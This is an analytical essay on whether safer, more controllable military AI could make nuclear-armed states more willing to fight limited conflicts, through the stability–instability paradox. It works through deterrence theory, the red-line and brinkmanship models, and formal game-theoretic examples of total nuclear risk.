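# The Stability–Instability Paradox and Safe, Controllable Military AI

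## What is the stability–instability paradox, and how might it apply to military AI?

The stability–instability paradox is a claim in international relations theory about rivals that both have nuclear weapons. The more secure they are against all-out nuclear war, the less likely they are to start one, but this security also makes lower-level conflict between them more likely.

Western strategists developed the paradox in the 1950s and 1960s with the United States and the Soviet Union in mind, and scholars later used it to explain the violence between India and Pakistan. States have already begun to build AI into their military postures and decision-making, according to the Belfer Center's *Code, Command, and Conflict* (2025). Many of the worries about this concern machines that fail or act too fast for the people in charge of them. *Revisiting the ‘stability–instability paradox’ in AI-enabled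 warfare* (Johnson, 2024) applies the paradox to these concerns. In its scenarios, AI speeds up the fighting and weakens human control, which makes a small clash more likely to end in nuclear use. But if the machines work, leaders who trust them not to start a war by mistake might become more willing to use force on a small scale.

### Deterrence and the second strike

Deterrence means keeping an opponent from acting by persuading them that it isn't worth it. A state can do this by threatening to punish an attack or by making the attack look likely to fail. Nuclear deterrence relies mostly on the threat of punishment, which works only if the state could still retaliate after being attacked.

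That condition is harder to meet than it sounds. Wohlstetter (1958) estimated in *The Delicate Balance of Terror* that if an enemy with ten thousand missiles attacked ten obsolete bombers, the chance of one bomber surviving would be about one in a million, even if they were kept at ten separate bases in very strong shelters. A journalist had thought that those bombers and ten hydrogen bombs would deter such an enemy. Survival is also only one of six requirements. A retaliatory force must also operate through years of peace at a bearable cost and without false alarms, receive the order to strike, reach enemy territory, get past the defenses, and destroy its targets.

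A force that clears all six gives its owner a secure second-strike capability, meaning it can absorb an attack and still inflict unacceptable damage in return. When both rivals have such a force, neither can escape retaliation by shooting first. Strategists call this condition mutual vulnerability, and one variant of it mutual assured destruction (MAD). The vulnerability is that of each side's society, as Kurita points out in *Revisiting Strategic Stability*; the weapons themselves have to be safe. Many arms controllers therefore came to distrust missile defenses and missiles accurate enough to hit other missiles, both of which threaten the other side's ability to strike back. When neither side's weapons are safe, the situation resembles what Wohlstetter called an old-fashioned Western gun duel, in which only the man who fires first has a reasonable hope of living.

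Strategic stability, in the narrow sense, is a situation in which no nuclear-armed rival feels pressure to strike first, even in a crisis. Many people use the term more loosely. The Carnegie Endowment (2013) observed that, at its broadest, it describes a world of peaceful and harmonious relations. Governments often leave it undefined. The 2010 US Nuclear Posture Review, for example, used "stable," "stability" and "instability" 49 times in its main text without defining any of them. The stability–instability paradox requires the narrow sense, because a relationship with more small wars in it could not be called stable if stability meant harmony.

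The Cold War shows both halves of the idea. In the 1950s American bombers were vulnerable to a surprise attack, so the United States planned to strike at the first sign of Soviet preparations. The Soviet Union had the same fear and developed a similar doctrine in the 1960s. Each side's plan gave the other more reason to strike quickly, and this pressure eased when both sides protected their weapons better. But the protected weapons also created a new problem. Western planners believed that the armies of the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact were stronger than their own, and had relied on the threat of American nuclear retaliation to keep them out of Western Europe. Once the Soviet Union could strike back, carrying out that threat would have been suicidal, and the planners feared that it would no longer deter a conventional invasion. The invasion never came, though scholars still dispute why.

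### The origin of the paradox

The British military writer B. H. Liddell Hart warned in 1954 that, to the extent that the hydrogen bomb made full-scale war less likely, it "increases the possibility of limited war pursued by widespread local aggression." Four years later, Wohlstetter treated the matter as settled, writing that strategic deterrence was "inadequate to answer limited provocation."

The American political scientist Glenn Snyder gave the idea its classic form. In *Deterrence and Defense* (1961), he suggested that the Soviets probably saw a range of minor ventures they could undertake without punishment. In a 1965 chapter he generalized the point, arguing that the more stable the nuclear balance is, the less stable the overall balance is at lower levels of violence. If neither side could disarm the other with a first strike, and both knew it, they would be "less inhibited about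 initiating conventional war," and even about the limited use of nuclear weapons. Snyder's mechanism therefore depends on what leaders believe about the balance as well as on the weapons themselves.

Snyder was less sure of this than his reputation suggests. In *The Stability-Instability Paradox* (Arms Control Wonk, 2010), the arms control analyst Michael Krepon notes that Snyder's chapter also said "one could argue precisely the opposite." Robert Jervis gave the claim its most general wording in 1984, writing that the more stable the balance between two rivals is against total nuclear war, the less stable it becomes for every smaller kind of fighting. Krepon compared nuclear retaliation to an insurance policy that left its holders ample room for crises, proxy wars and mischief.

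Scholars word the paradox similarly but disagree about its cause. Kurita notes that they still lack a shared definition, especially of how the paradox works. Some think a secure balance limits escalation, while others think small-scale aggression benefits the aggressor because escalation might not stay limited.

### The lower levels of conflict

The "lower levels" of conflict include limited conflict, which is fighting that both sides keep well below all-out war in aims, means or area. In the Kargil War of 1999, India and Pakistan fought in the mountains of Kashmir a year after both had tested nuclear weapons, but neither expanded the fighting into a general war.

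Coercion is the use of threats or limited harm to change what another state does. The American bombing of North Vietnam in the 1960s began as coercion. *Strategic Stability and Its Limits* recounts that the Johnson administration meant the bombing to send signals rather than to defeat North Vietnam's armies, and hoped that a measured, graduated campaign would make Hanoi stop supporting the insurgency in the South. The economist Thomas Schelling, whose ideas inspired the campaign, was also the thinker most closely associated with strategic stability. Theories of coercion and strategic stability developed together, but they conflict because coercion makes use of the danger of war that strategic stability is meant to remove.

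A gray-zone operation is a hostile act below the level that would normally bring an open military response. Typical examples are sabotage, cyber intrusion and harassment at sea. RAND (2016) described how a state can use such acts to stretch others' thresholds for aggressive behavior, so that what once looked like a provocation comes to look normal. Chinese interceptions of ships and aircraft in the South China Sea are a current example.

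### Three kinds of escalation

Any of these can escalate. *Understanding Escalation* (Mazarr, Massicot and colleagues, 2025) uses a definition from earlier RAND work, in which escalation is an increase in the intensity or scope of a conflict that crosses a threshold at least one participant considers significant. The increase may be in geographic scope, war aims, the level of violence or the kind of weapon used. Because the threshold depends on the participants' judgment, one side can cross it without noticing.

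Deliberate escalation happens when a state knowingly intensifies a conflict, as Germany did with unrestricted submarine warfare in the First World War. Inadvertent escalation happens when a state acts deliberately but does not foresee the effect on its opponent. In late 1950, for example, United Nations forces drove north through Korea toward the Chinese border. American leaders had considered and dismissed the possibility that China would intervene, but China sent in its army, and the war continued for more than two years. Accidental escalation comes from a malfunction, a mistake or an unauthorized act, such as a pilot bombing the wrong side of a border.

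Accidental and inadvertent escalation are easy to confuse. Wohlstetter's list of nuclear accidents, for example, included mechanical or electronic failure, aberrant behavior by individuals, and governments misreading an enemy's intentions. Escalation from the first two is accidental, as the term is used here. The third is usually closer to inadvertent escalation, because a government that acts on a misreading has made a choice.

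Each kind of escalation also has different remedies. Threats can deter deliberate escalation. Clearer knowledge of the other side's thresholds reduces inadvertent escalation, while training, discipline and sound equipment reduce accidental escalation. Safer AI mainly helps with the accidental kind, which limits what it can do. The think tank CNAS (2024) argued that truly inadvertent wars are rare, with few historical examples of conflicts that broke out without policymakers' authorization. If so, much of the danger lies in decisions that better engineering would not prevent.

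### What "safe and controllable" means

Military AI is not a single weapon. CNAS (2021) described it as a general-purpose technology with many applications, any of which could improve or undermine stability. It makes more sense, then, to ask whether a particular system is safe in a particular use. Safe and controllable military AI has three properties:

- **Few malfunctions.** The system does what its designers intended, in the conditions where it has to operate.
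- **Obedience to command.** It carries out the orders of its own chain of command, including orders to stop.
- **No unauthorized escalation.** It does not cross a threshold, for instance by firing first, unless someone with the authority to decide has approved that step.

These correspond roughly to the measures that Johnson (2025) recommended in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability*: testing for reliability under stress and hostile interference, human oversight, and fail-safe mechanisms. The same policy note contains a fictional "2030 Flash War" in which these safeguards are missing. A Taiwanese patrol boat collides with a Chinese autonomous vessel. Chinese command software classifies the collision as a deliberate provocation and recommends countermeasures. Taiwanese systems automatically deploy missile batteries, and officers on both sides cannot keep up. A limited nuclear exchange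 follows within 48 hours. Johnson wrote the story to illustrate a danger and does not estimate how likely it is.

A system can have one of these properties without the other. A drone programmed to attack any vessel within a certain radius may work flawlessly and still fire a first shot that no commander wanted. Another drone may obey every order it receives but go off course whenever an enemy jams its navigation.

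An early attempt to build in the third property predates AI. Under the "fail-safe" rule that the US Strategic Air Command adopted in the 1950s, bombers that took off on a serious but uncertain warning had to turn back unless they received a specific order to continue, so they would also turn back if the radio failed. If they had instead been told to continue unless recalled, a false alarm and one broken radio could have started a war. Wohlstetter praised the rule for reducing the risk of accident without leaving the bombers exposed on the ground. The rule also made it tolerable for commanders to launch armed bombers on ambiguous evidence. These launches were a precaution against surprise attack, not an act of aggression, but they show how a control measure can widen the range of actions a military is willing to take.

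None of the three properties concerns the purpose of the operation. For example, a state that wants to drive a neighbor's fishing fleet away from a disputed reef could send a hundred uncrewed boats to block the approaches, with orders to crowd the fishing vessels but never to ram them or open fire. If the boats do not break down, follow every instruction, withdraw when told, and stay within the limits the government has approved, the system is safe and controllable by the definition above, even though it is being used for a gray-zone campaign. The boats' restraint may be what makes the plan attractive, since human crews might lose their tempers or improvise when provoked. The neighbor could still decide that the blockade is intolerable and shoot, which would be escalation even though the boats had behaved as intended.

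### The hypothesis as a chain

The idea that safe AI could make states bolder breaks into four links, each of which researchers can test separately:

1. Military AI becomes safer and more controllable.
2. Leaders believe that it has.
3. They therefore expect less escalation risk, meaning a lower probability that a limited conflict, once begun, ends in catastrophe.
4. They use limited force more often.

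The first link is an engineering question that can be examined through trials, failure records and adversarial testing. The second depends on people, and it can hold or fail regardless of how well the engineering works. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* argues that psychology and organizational behavior will shape how humans engage with AI more than the technology itself will. Leaders may distrust a dependable system or trust a poor one too much. If they trust a poor one, the later links could operate with no real gain in safety, which would be the worst combination. An article in The Insider likewise emphasizes the choices militaries make, such as which developers and algorithms they rely on and how their personnel integrate the systems.

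The third link may be weaker than it first appears. Mazarr and colleagues drew up 15 factors for judging how escalatory an American policy option would be. Most concern the rival or the setting, such as how intense the rivalry is, whether a crisis is already under way, whether the option threatens the rival's leadership or nuclear forces, and whether it would kill the rival's people. None covers the reliability of the acting state's own equipment, although the report does warn that mistakes and accidents can make a real crisis very hard to control. A leader who used these factors would lower their estimate of escalation risk only a little on learning that the drones no longer malfunction. But leaders may not reason that way, and they may give more weight to a risk they can see and fix than to one that depends on what an opponent is thinking.

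The fourth link holds only if fear of escalation was restraining a state that already had some reason to use force. Kurita makes the equivalent point about nuclear weapons, that a secure balance gives a state that wants to change the status quo more room to act, but the state still has to decide whether to do so. There is little direct evidence for the nuclear paradox and even less for AI. Johnson noted in 2024 that nobody had used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, that no two nuclear powers had fought a war with AI-enabled forces, and that qualitative studies of the paradox rely heavily on only two pairs of rivals.

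## Why would less danger of all-out war lead to more limited conflict?

Snyder's argument begins with two rivals that both have a secure second-strike capability. Each can credibly threaten to answer a nuclear attack with nuclear weapons, but a threat to answer a conventional attack that way is no longer believable, because carrying it out would be suicidal. Each arsenal therefore deters the use of the other but little else. Kurita writes that below the nuclear level, the situation is close to one in which neither side has nuclear weapons. A state with the stronger army and a reason to use it can then do so without much fear of nuclear retaliation.

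The same reasoning explains why insecure arsenals might keep the peace. If missiles are vulnerable, a border war gives both sides a reason to fire them first. If both governments see that a small war would probably turn nuclear, neither wants one. *Nuclear Stability and Conventional Conflict* (Kroenig and Trager, 2015) formalizes this argument in a model. On this account, protecting the missiles removes a danger that had discouraged both sides from fighting a small war.

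Snyder also thought that the nuclear and conventional balances affect each other, although people quote this part of the argument less often. The two balances "impinge on each other," in a phrase that Johnson picks out, and a limited conflict can upset the nuclear balance even if leaders started it because that balance was stable. Snyder's examples included an exchange of threats and counterthreats, a conventional war that one side is in danger of losing, and a limited nuclear strike by the opponent. Any of these could make it much more dangerous not to strike first. A government with a secure arsenal has no reason to strike first in peacetime, but it may see one when its army is collapsing and it expects the enemy to use nuclear weapons next.

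Kurita, following the political scientist Charles Glaser, divides Western strategists into three schools of thought on what to do. The damage limitation school wanted to escape mutual vulnerability through missile defenses and preemptive strikes on Soviet nuclear forces, which would make American nuclear threats believable again. The military denial school accepted vulnerability but wanted a range of smaller nuclear options so that the West could fight and win a limited nuclear war. The punitive retaliation school considered both programs unnecessary because it believed that even a slight risk of an all-out war that neither side wanted was enough to deter a Soviet invasion.

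### Two models of the paradox

The two models that Christopher Watterson distinguished in 2017, and that Johnson later applied to AI, differ in a similar way. In both models, secure arsenals encourage low-level aggression, but the aggressor's reasons are different in each.

In the red-line model, the nuclear balance limits how far a conflict can escalate. Both governments recognize a line that neither will cross and treat everything below it as ordinary military competition. The aggressor attacks because the risk of nuclear war seems negligible, and the side with the stronger forces should win.

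In the brinkmanship model, the aggressor attacks because the risk that the fighting will escalate out of control is large enough to frighten the opponent. Both sides know the risk, and the aggressor hopes the opponent will find it unbearable first. The side with more resolve (greater willingness to run the risk) wins, even if it has the weaker army.

### The threat that leaves something to chance

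The danger in the brinkmanship model needs explaining, because if carrying out a nuclear threat is suicidal, the opponent can assume that the threatener will back down. Schelling (1980) argued in *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, that a state can make a believable threat if the final decision is partly out of its control. The opponent then only has to believe that nuclear war might happen whatever the state chooses.

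Schelling called this "the threat that leaves something to chance." The chance might come from a false alarm, a mechanical failure, an officer who panics, or a government that misreads its enemy. A crisis makes such events more likely, because forces go on alert and have reason to react quickly. An aggressor that causes a crisis therefore raises the risk of war for both sides, even if the defender doesn't intend to start one.

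Schelling imagined two people in a rowing boat. If one threatens to drown them both unless the other rows, the threat is hard to believe. But if the first starts rocking the boat, and it really could tip over, the other may well pick up the oars. Schelling compared a 1 percent weekly risk of disaster to suffering 1 percent of that disaster every week. At that rate, the cumulative chance of disaster is nearly 10 percent after ten weeks and about 41 percent after a year, so the opponent has a reason to give in early.

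A limited war causes direct losses, such as casualties and lost territory, and also exposes both sides to a greater risk of general war. Because of this added risk, a state may gain from threatening a limited war that it does not expect to win. Schelling suggested that the side in danger of losing might prefer to keep the risk of all-out war moderate but above zero. The same reasoning applies to smaller hostile acts, including blockading ports and jamming communications, many of which would now count as gray-zone operations.

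A moderate risk is also safer for the state making the threat. If a state threatens a one-in-twenty chance of all-out war and the opponent goes ahead anyway, both still have nineteen-to-one odds of surviving. But a state that lowers its own risk also lowers its opponent's, and Schelling warned that "it may degrade the threat to put too much safety in it."

### A border incursion under each model

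Suppose a nuclear-armed state sends two battalions across a disputed mountain border at night to seize a ridge above its rival's supply road. The rival also has a secure nuclear arsenal.

Under the red-line model, the invading government assumes that nobody would start a nuclear war over a few square kilometers of rock, so it mainly considers whether its troops can hold the ridge. The rival assumes the same and feels free to bring up artillery and aircraft, as long as it stays below the nuclear line. If the invader expects to lose that fight, it has little reason to start it.

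Under the brinkmanship model, the same government might send the battalions even if it expected to lose a long fight. To retake the ridge, the rival might have to bomb supply depots across the border. Some depots could be near missile units. Those units would go on alert, and a local commander who lost contact with the capital might act without orders. The rival may decide that the ridge isn't worth the danger and leave the troops where they are.

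The balance of conventional forces affects which model makes sense. S. Paul Kapur's *India and Pakistan's Unstable Peace* (2005) argued that the paradox encouraged violence between the United States and the Soviet Union but does not explain the conflict between India and Pakistan. In Kurita's account of Kapur's reasoning, a firm cap on escalation would hurt a weaker aggressor, because its stronger rival could hit back with its whole army. To deter that, the weaker state needs a serious danger that a large conventional war would turn nuclear. Even this gives it only partial protection, because it doesn't want a nuclear war either and would struggle to deter a counterattack in proportion to its own first move. Kurita concludes that weaker challengers are safer using local probes, paramilitary forces and proxies.

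### What the models predict

*How to Think About Nuclear Crises* (Bell and Macdonald, 2019) compares brinkmanship crises with "stability-instability" crises, which closely resemble the red-line model. The table combines Bell and Macdonald's expectations with Watterson's.

| | Red-line model | Brinkmanship model |
|---|---|---|
| **How often crises occur** | Relatively often, sometimes over minor stakes | Less often, and over important interests |
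| **How intense they become** | Conventional fighting can grow considerably without much nuclear fear | Each increase in fighting brings more fear of losing control |
| **How likely they are to turn nuclear** | Very unlikely | Unlikely by choice, but always possible through loss of control |
| **What decides the outcome** | The conventional balance | The balance of resolve |

Bell and Macdonald distinguish the two types by controllability, meaning the leaders' ability to decide for themselves how far a crisis escalates. They assess it by each side's command and control, the clarity of its red lines, the chance that conventional operations will involve nuclear forces, and how the rivals communicate. Even in a controllable crisis, if one side sees an advantage in using nuclear weapons first, its leaders could escalate to nuclear war through a series of deliberate decisions. Bell and Macdonald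 call this a "staircase" crisis.

They also think that each model can be right in different circumstances, whereas Watterson considered them mutually exclusive. History may not settle the matter, because a long run of crises without nuclear use would fit both the red-line model and a small risk that had not yet led to disaster. If each crisis carried an independent 1 percent chance of nuclear war, the world would still have about a 60 percent chance of getting through fifty crises without one. Schelling made the same point with Russian roulette, which doesn't become safer because someone has survived it once.

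Theorists also disagree about how nuclear stability affects the intensity and frequency of conflict. In *Nuclear Brinkmanship, Limited War, and Military Power* (2015), Robert Powell modeled states that run more risk when they use more military power. According to the Rising Powers Initiative's summary, a less stable nuclear balance in this model makes intense conflict less likely but low-level conflict more likely. Kroenig and Trager likewise concede that instability can make conflict more frequent when nuclear war starts by chance, though they expect such cases to be exceptions.

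### How firm is the cap?

Robert Jervis accepted the logic of the paradox but doubted that the cap would be so dependable. According to Johnson, Jervis thought the stabilizing effect of secure arsenals was "not trivial" but "not so powerful." Leaders have imperfect information and imperfect control over their forces, so even low-level aggression could begin a chain of events that nobody could entirely foresee or control. In a crisis, leaders also tend to regard their own moves as reasonable and similar moves by the other side as hostile, so both governments can escalate while each believes it is the more restrained.

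The Cold War offers some support for this view. American experts widely believed that nuclear weapons helped deter a conventional invasion of Western Europe, even after the Soviet Union could retaliate. If they were right, the nuclear danger was still restraining armies when Snyder's logic suggested that it should not. The evidence is weak, however, because scholars still disagree about whether Soviet leaders wanted to invade. *Just Like Yesterday?* (2023) found that four books reinforced the idea that fear of inadvertent escalation holds back war between mutually vulnerable rivals, although the books are otherwise skeptical that nuclear weapons reduce competition between states.

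Leaders can believe in a firm cap even if it doesn't exist. Alexander George and Richard Smoke, whom Johnson cites, found that deterrence often failed because the aggressor thought it could control the risks. The red-line model could therefore describe leaders' beliefs well, while the brinkmanship model better describes the danger they are in.

### What safer AI would change

These models come from the study of nuclear weapons, so their implications for AI are inferences. Under the red-line model, unreliable AI weakens the cap on escalation. If border drones might mistake a patrol for an invasion and open fire, a government must worry that a minor incursion could start a much larger war. Dependable drones would reduce that worry, which is a reason for restraint. They would do less to embolden leaders who already consider the nuclear risk negligible.

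Bell and Macdonald's framework also implies that if safer AI made crises more controllable, some brinkmanship crises would become stability-instability crises, which they expect states to enter more willingly and over smaller stakes. But a drone that obeys orders would mainly improve command and control. It would not clarify the rival's red lines or give the two governments a better way to talk.

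Under the brinkmanship model, safer AI reduces the danger that makes threats effective. Suppose the state that lost the ridge considers nuclear war 1,000 times as bad as losing it. For simplicity, assume a counterattack would certainly succeed and would have no downside except the risk of nuclear war. The state should then counterattack only if that risk is below 1 in 1,000. It should give up the ridge if the risk is 1 in 200, but counterattack if safer AI on both sides cuts the risk to 1 in 2,000.

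An invader that foresees this may decide not to take the ridge. In that case, safer AI would discourage aggression, especially by weaker states that depend on the danger of escalation for protection. But the invader might instead frighten its rival in another way, such as by attacking along a wider front or putting its missile forces on alert. Jervis compared this to the game of chicken, in which two drivers head toward each other and the first to swerve loses. Better brakes would not make the game safer, because the drivers would go faster to stay just as intimidating. Johnson applies the comparison to AI in nuclear command and control, arguing that both sides would adjust their behavior until it again seemed dangerous enough to serve their goals.

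Obedient machines are also poor tools for making this kind of threat. Schelling imagined a box containing a roulette wheel that might start a total war on any given day. Its owner could not switch it off, so the opponent could remove the danger only by giving in. If the owner could switch it off, the opponent might wait for that to happen. A fleet of drones that reliably obeys a recall order has the same weakness. To restore the pressure, a government might give the drones more freedom to fire or make them harder to recall, but it would then lose some of the control that made them safe.

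But machines are only one source of danger. Pauly and McDermott, in *The Psychology of Nuclear Brinkmanship* (2023), identify three: accidents, leaders' limited self-control, and their limited control over other people. They argue that brinkmanship can work even when leaders have full control of their nuclear forces, because an opponent cannot be sure what a frightened or humiliated person will choose to do. If machine failures accounted for half of the original 1-in-200 risk on the ridge, perfect machines would reduce it only to 1 in 400. The defender in the example would still find that too dangerous, so the invader would keep the ridge.

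## Does safer AI lower the total risk of catastrophe?

Safer AI can make each conflict less likely to end in nuclear war while giving states a reason to fight more of them. The overall danger depends on both effects. Suppose two rivals fight N limited conflicts in a decade, each with a chance q of turning nuclear. Suppose there is also a chance b that nuclear war starts outside any conflict, for example through a false alarm in peacetime. As long as these chances are small, the total risk for the decade, R, is approximately:

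R ≈ b + N × q

If the rivals fight two conflicts, each with a 1 percent chance of turning nuclear, the conflicts add about 2 percentage points to the total risk. If safer AI halves the risk of each conflict, the gain disappears once the rivals fight four. If it cuts that risk to a tenth, they would have to fight twenty to cancel the gain.

The value of q also depends on how the states fight. An armored offensive is more dangerous than a coast guard blockade, so leaders who trust their AI systems could raise the total risk by using more force, even if the number of conflicts stayed the same. Conventional wars also kill people even if none turns nuclear.

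The stability–instability paradox is a claim about N, and it can be true even if R does not increase. In Kroenig and Trager's model, one of two states may start a conventional war, after which both simultaneously decide whether to launch nuclear weapons. They focus on an equilibrium (a set of strategies that neither side gains by abandoning alone) in which the states fight conventionally only when neither wants to strike first with nuclear weapons. In that equilibrium, securing the arsenals leads to more conventional wars, but none of them turns nuclear. Nuclear war happens in this model only if a state chooses it, whereas safer AI mainly affects nuclear wars that nobody chooses. Studying the effect of safer AI therefore requires models in which escalation can happen by chance.

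### More force, more risk

Robert Powell's 2015 model of brinkmanship includes a trade-off that leaders have faced in real crises. Using more force makes a state more likely to win if events stay under control, but it also makes events more likely to get out of control. Standard accounts of brinkmanship give military strength almost no role, because in them the side with more resolve wins.

In the model, a challenger first decides how much force to use, which determines its chance of winning a conventional war. The defender then decides how much nuclear risk to attach to the fighting, which it can do without changing either side's chance of winning (Schram 2025, *Conflicts that Leave Something to Chance*). In the *Appendix for “Conflicts that Leave Something to Chance”* (2025), Schram compares the defender's move to raising the alert level of its forces, and questions whether an opponent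 would believe it, since a state could pretend that its forces were on a hair trigger.

*Nuclear Brinkmanship and Military Power* (2012), the Saltzman Institute's announcement of a lecture by Powell on an earlier version of this work, outlines how the challenger decides how much force to use. If both sides know that the challenger has more resolve, it adds force until a slightly better chance of victory no longer outweighs the added nuclear risk. If both know that the defender has more resolve, the challenger limits its force so that the defender cannot win by raising the risk. Brinkmanship crises happen only when the balance of resolve is uncertain. The challenger may then use a great deal of force, and both sides may run a high risk.

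Powell's *Nuclear Brinkmanship, Limited War, and Military Power* defines a more stable balance as one in which each addition of force raises nuclear risk by less. Powell proves that such a balance makes intense conflict more common and low-level conflict rarer. This supports the paradox only for major conventional fighting and contradicts it for minor clashes. Because the result concerns how often each level of conflict occurs, it doesn't settle whether the total risk of nuclear war rises or falls.

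If AI made additional force less likely to cause unwanted escalation, it would weaken Powell's trade-off. By analogy, the main danger would then be larger wars, and there would be less reason to expect more harassment at sea. *Threading the Needle* (2025) argues that a state can coerce a nuclear-armed opponent more successfully if it has a limited conventional option that would work on the battlefield without crossing the escalation thresholds the state wants to respect. Dependable AI could create more options of this kind, giving states a related reason to use such forces for coercion, though this is an inference.

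### When safer options lead to riskier choices

*Mechanism Design Goes to Nuclear War* (Kenkel and Schram, 2024) gives an example of how a state might use up a safety gain by choosing more force. A challenger tries to take something worth 1 to the defender. The defender can respond cautiously, which preserves 0.4 of the value and carries a 5 percent risk of nuclear war, or forcefully, which preserves 0.75 and carries a 20 percent risk. The defender's payoff from nuclear war is −2. These figures are far from realistic, but they keep the comparison simple. The cautious response has an expected value of 0.28 and the forceful one 0.20, so the defender responds cautiously.

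The first row of the table gives their original case. The other rows apply hypothetical safety improvements to it.

| Change in the risks | Value of caution | Value of force | Defender's choice | Nuclear risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.28 | 0.20 | Caution | 5% |
| Half the original risk | 0.34 | 0.48 | Force | 10% |
| One-tenth of the original risk | 0.39 | 0.70 | Force | 2% |
| Four percentage points less for each | 0.38 | 0.31 | Caution | 1% |

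Halving both risks doubles the total risk of catastrophe, because the defender switches to the forceful response. Cutting them to a tenth also makes the defender switch, but everyone is still safer than before. In the last row, the improvement removes a hazard that was equally large in both responses, such as a faulty early-warning system that any crisis might trigger. This gives the defender no new reason to use force, so it stays cautious and gets the full safety benefit. Safety measures that make additional force less dangerous are therefore more likely to raise the total risk than those that remove a danger common to every option.

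Kenkel and Schram also include a more resolved defender, for whom nuclear war is a loss of only 1. This defender chooses force from the start and has no stronger response to move to, so halving the risks cuts its danger from 20 to 10 percent. If the two types are equally common, as in the original example, the average risk falls from 12.5 to 10 percent. Changes in behavior offset most of the improvement.

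### How long the war lasts

Schram's 2025 model drops Powell's assumption that more force always means more risk. A state that deploys overwhelming force may end a war before an accident happens, while evenly matched armies can fight for a long time, which makes an accident more likely.

A defender and a challenger both want an asset, but neither would deliberately start a nuclear war over it. The defender first chooses the strength of its forces, which sets p, its chance of winning a conventional war. The challenger then decides whether to try to take the asset. If it tries, the defender either yields or fights.

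A war can end in two ways, each with its own hazard rate, meaning how likely that ending is per unit of time while the war continues. It ends in a nuclear exchange at rate n and conventionally at rate α/(p(1−p)), where α reflects how quickly wars are generally decided. The chance that a war ends in a nuclear exchange is therefore:

n / (n + α/(p(1−p)))

If α is 0.25, the conventional rate is 1 when the sides are evenly matched and about 2.8 when the defender has a 90 percent chance of winning. When n is small, the lopsided war has slightly more than a third of the nuclear risk of the evenly matched one, because it ends sooner.

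Schram calls n "nuclear instability." It is higher when either side is more prone to accidents, leaves launch decisions to local commanders or automated systems, or has a larger arsenal. It is also higher when the fighting is near important nuclear infrastructure or involves tactical nuclear weapons. These factors include some of the dangers that people associate with military AI, so making AI safer would lower n.

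Schram finds that war becomes more common as n falls, so the paradox holds here even though wars can turn nuclear by accident. The result also holds when the challenger is unsure how much the defender values the asset.

### A worked example

The following numbers are invented. α is 0.25, and p is 0.5 because the sides are evenly matched. The asset is worth 1 to the challenger and 4 to the defender. Each side loses 0.1 per unit of time while fighting and would lose 100 in a nuclear war.

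With these numbers, the conventional hazard rate is 1. If challenged, the defender prefers fighting to yielding when:

0.5 × 4 − 100n − 0.1 > 0, which means n < 0.019

A challenger that expects the defender to fight goes ahead only when:

0.5 × 1 − 100n − 0.1 > 0, which means n < 0.004

| Nuclear instability (n) | What happens | Nuclear risk from the dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Above 0.019 | The defender would yield, so the challenger takes the asset | 0 |
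| Between 0.004 and 0.019 | The defender would fight, so the challenger stays out | 0 |
| Just below 0.004 | They fight | About 0.4% |
| 0.001 | They fight | About 0.1% |
| 0.0001 | They fight | About 0.01% |

Improving safety from 0.01 to 0.001 makes a war about a tenth as likely to turn nuclear. But at 0.01 the challenger would not start a war, so the total risk rises from zero to 0.1 percent. Further improvement lowers that risk back toward zero. In this example, the most dangerous systems are those just safe enough for the challenger to accept a fight.

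By contrast, an earlier improvement, from 0.03 to 0.01, prevents an attack. At 0.03 the defender is too afraid of escalation to fight and loses the asset. At 0.01 it is willing to fight, and the challenger knows this and does not attack.

The zeros in the table depend on Schram's simplifying assumption that there is no nuclear danger outside war, which makes b zero in the formula at the start of this section. Schram notes that the model does not cover the Cuban missile crisis for this reason. Suppose that the systems with n = 0.01 also carried a 0.5 percent risk of causing a nuclear war in peacetime, and that safer versions reduced this to 0.05 percent. The total risk would fall from 0.5 percent to 0.15 percent, even though the two states would now be at war.

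Machine failures may also be too small a part of the danger for safer AI to change the challenger's decision, as on the disputed ridge. If they account for 0.003 of a total n of 0.01, even perfect AI would only lower n to 0.007, and the challenger would still stay out.

### What changes if the defender can build a larger army?

The example holds p at 0.5, whereas in Schram's game the defender chooses it. As safer systems make war less frightening, the defender can try to keep the challenger out by making victory less likely. To do so, it needs a chance of winning of at least:

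0.25 / (0.1 + 100n)

The required chance of a defender victory is 50 percent at n = 0.004, as in the original example. It rises to 62.5 percent at 0.003 and about 83 percent at 0.002. At 0.0015 the defender would have to be certain of victory, so no army is strong enough. If larger armies were cheap, war would begin only once n fell close to 0.0015, so its nuclear risk would be at most about 0.15 percent. Conventional strength would have made up for some of the lost fear of nuclear war. If armies were expensive, the defender might give up the asset or fight instead of building a larger army.

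Schram also examines a version in which the defender can choose n at no cost. A defender already willing to fight may choose more instability because it can then hold off the challenger with a smaller army, while a reluctant defender may choose less. By analogy, some governments, but not all, would have a strategic reason to leave their military AI less safe than they could make it.

Only the defender can arm in Schram's main model, so some of these results might not hold if the challenger could respond by building up its own forces.

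### From one dispute to many

In the worked example, the total risk jumps when n falls below 0.004 because there is only one challenger. Real disputes differ in how much the challenger wants the asset. Suppose there are many disputes with the same numbers as before, including evenly matched armies, except that the asset's value to the challenger is spread evenly between 0 and 2. As systems become safer, the challengers who value the asset most start fighting first.

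| Nuclear instability (n) | Disputes that become wars | Nuclear risk per war | Nuclear risk per dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.009 | None | No wars | 0 |
| 0.008 | 10% | 0.8% | 0.08% |
| 0.0045 | 45% | 0.45% | 0.20% |
| 0.001 | 80% | 0.10% | 0.08% |
| 0.0001 | 89% | 0.01% | 0.01% |

Instead of jumping, the total nuclear risk now rises and then falls. As the chance that a war turns nuclear drops from 0.008 to 0.001, the number of wars grows eightfold, so the total nuclear risk is the same at both ends. People looking only at nuclear risk would conclude that the improvement had made no difference, even though 70 percent of the disputes had gone from peace to war.

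Once most challengers who might fight are already fighting, further safety improvements can add few new wars, so their main effect is to lower the risk of catastrophe in each war. A small improvement can therefore raise the total risk even when a large one would lower it, and there is no reason to expect real military AI to start at any particular level of safety.

### When instability weakens deterrence

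Schram finds that more instability can make deterrence fail more often, counting any challenge as a failure even if the defender yields without a fight. A challenger that does not want a war may still act if it believes that the defender wants one even less.

This is most likely when neither side values the asset very highly. The challenger can then count on the defender's reluctance to risk nuclear war over something minor. When both value the asset highly, the defender is usually willing to fight, and more danger helps by discouraging the challenger. Schram suggests Cold War West Germany as an example of a highly valued asset, and places outside Europe as less valued ones.

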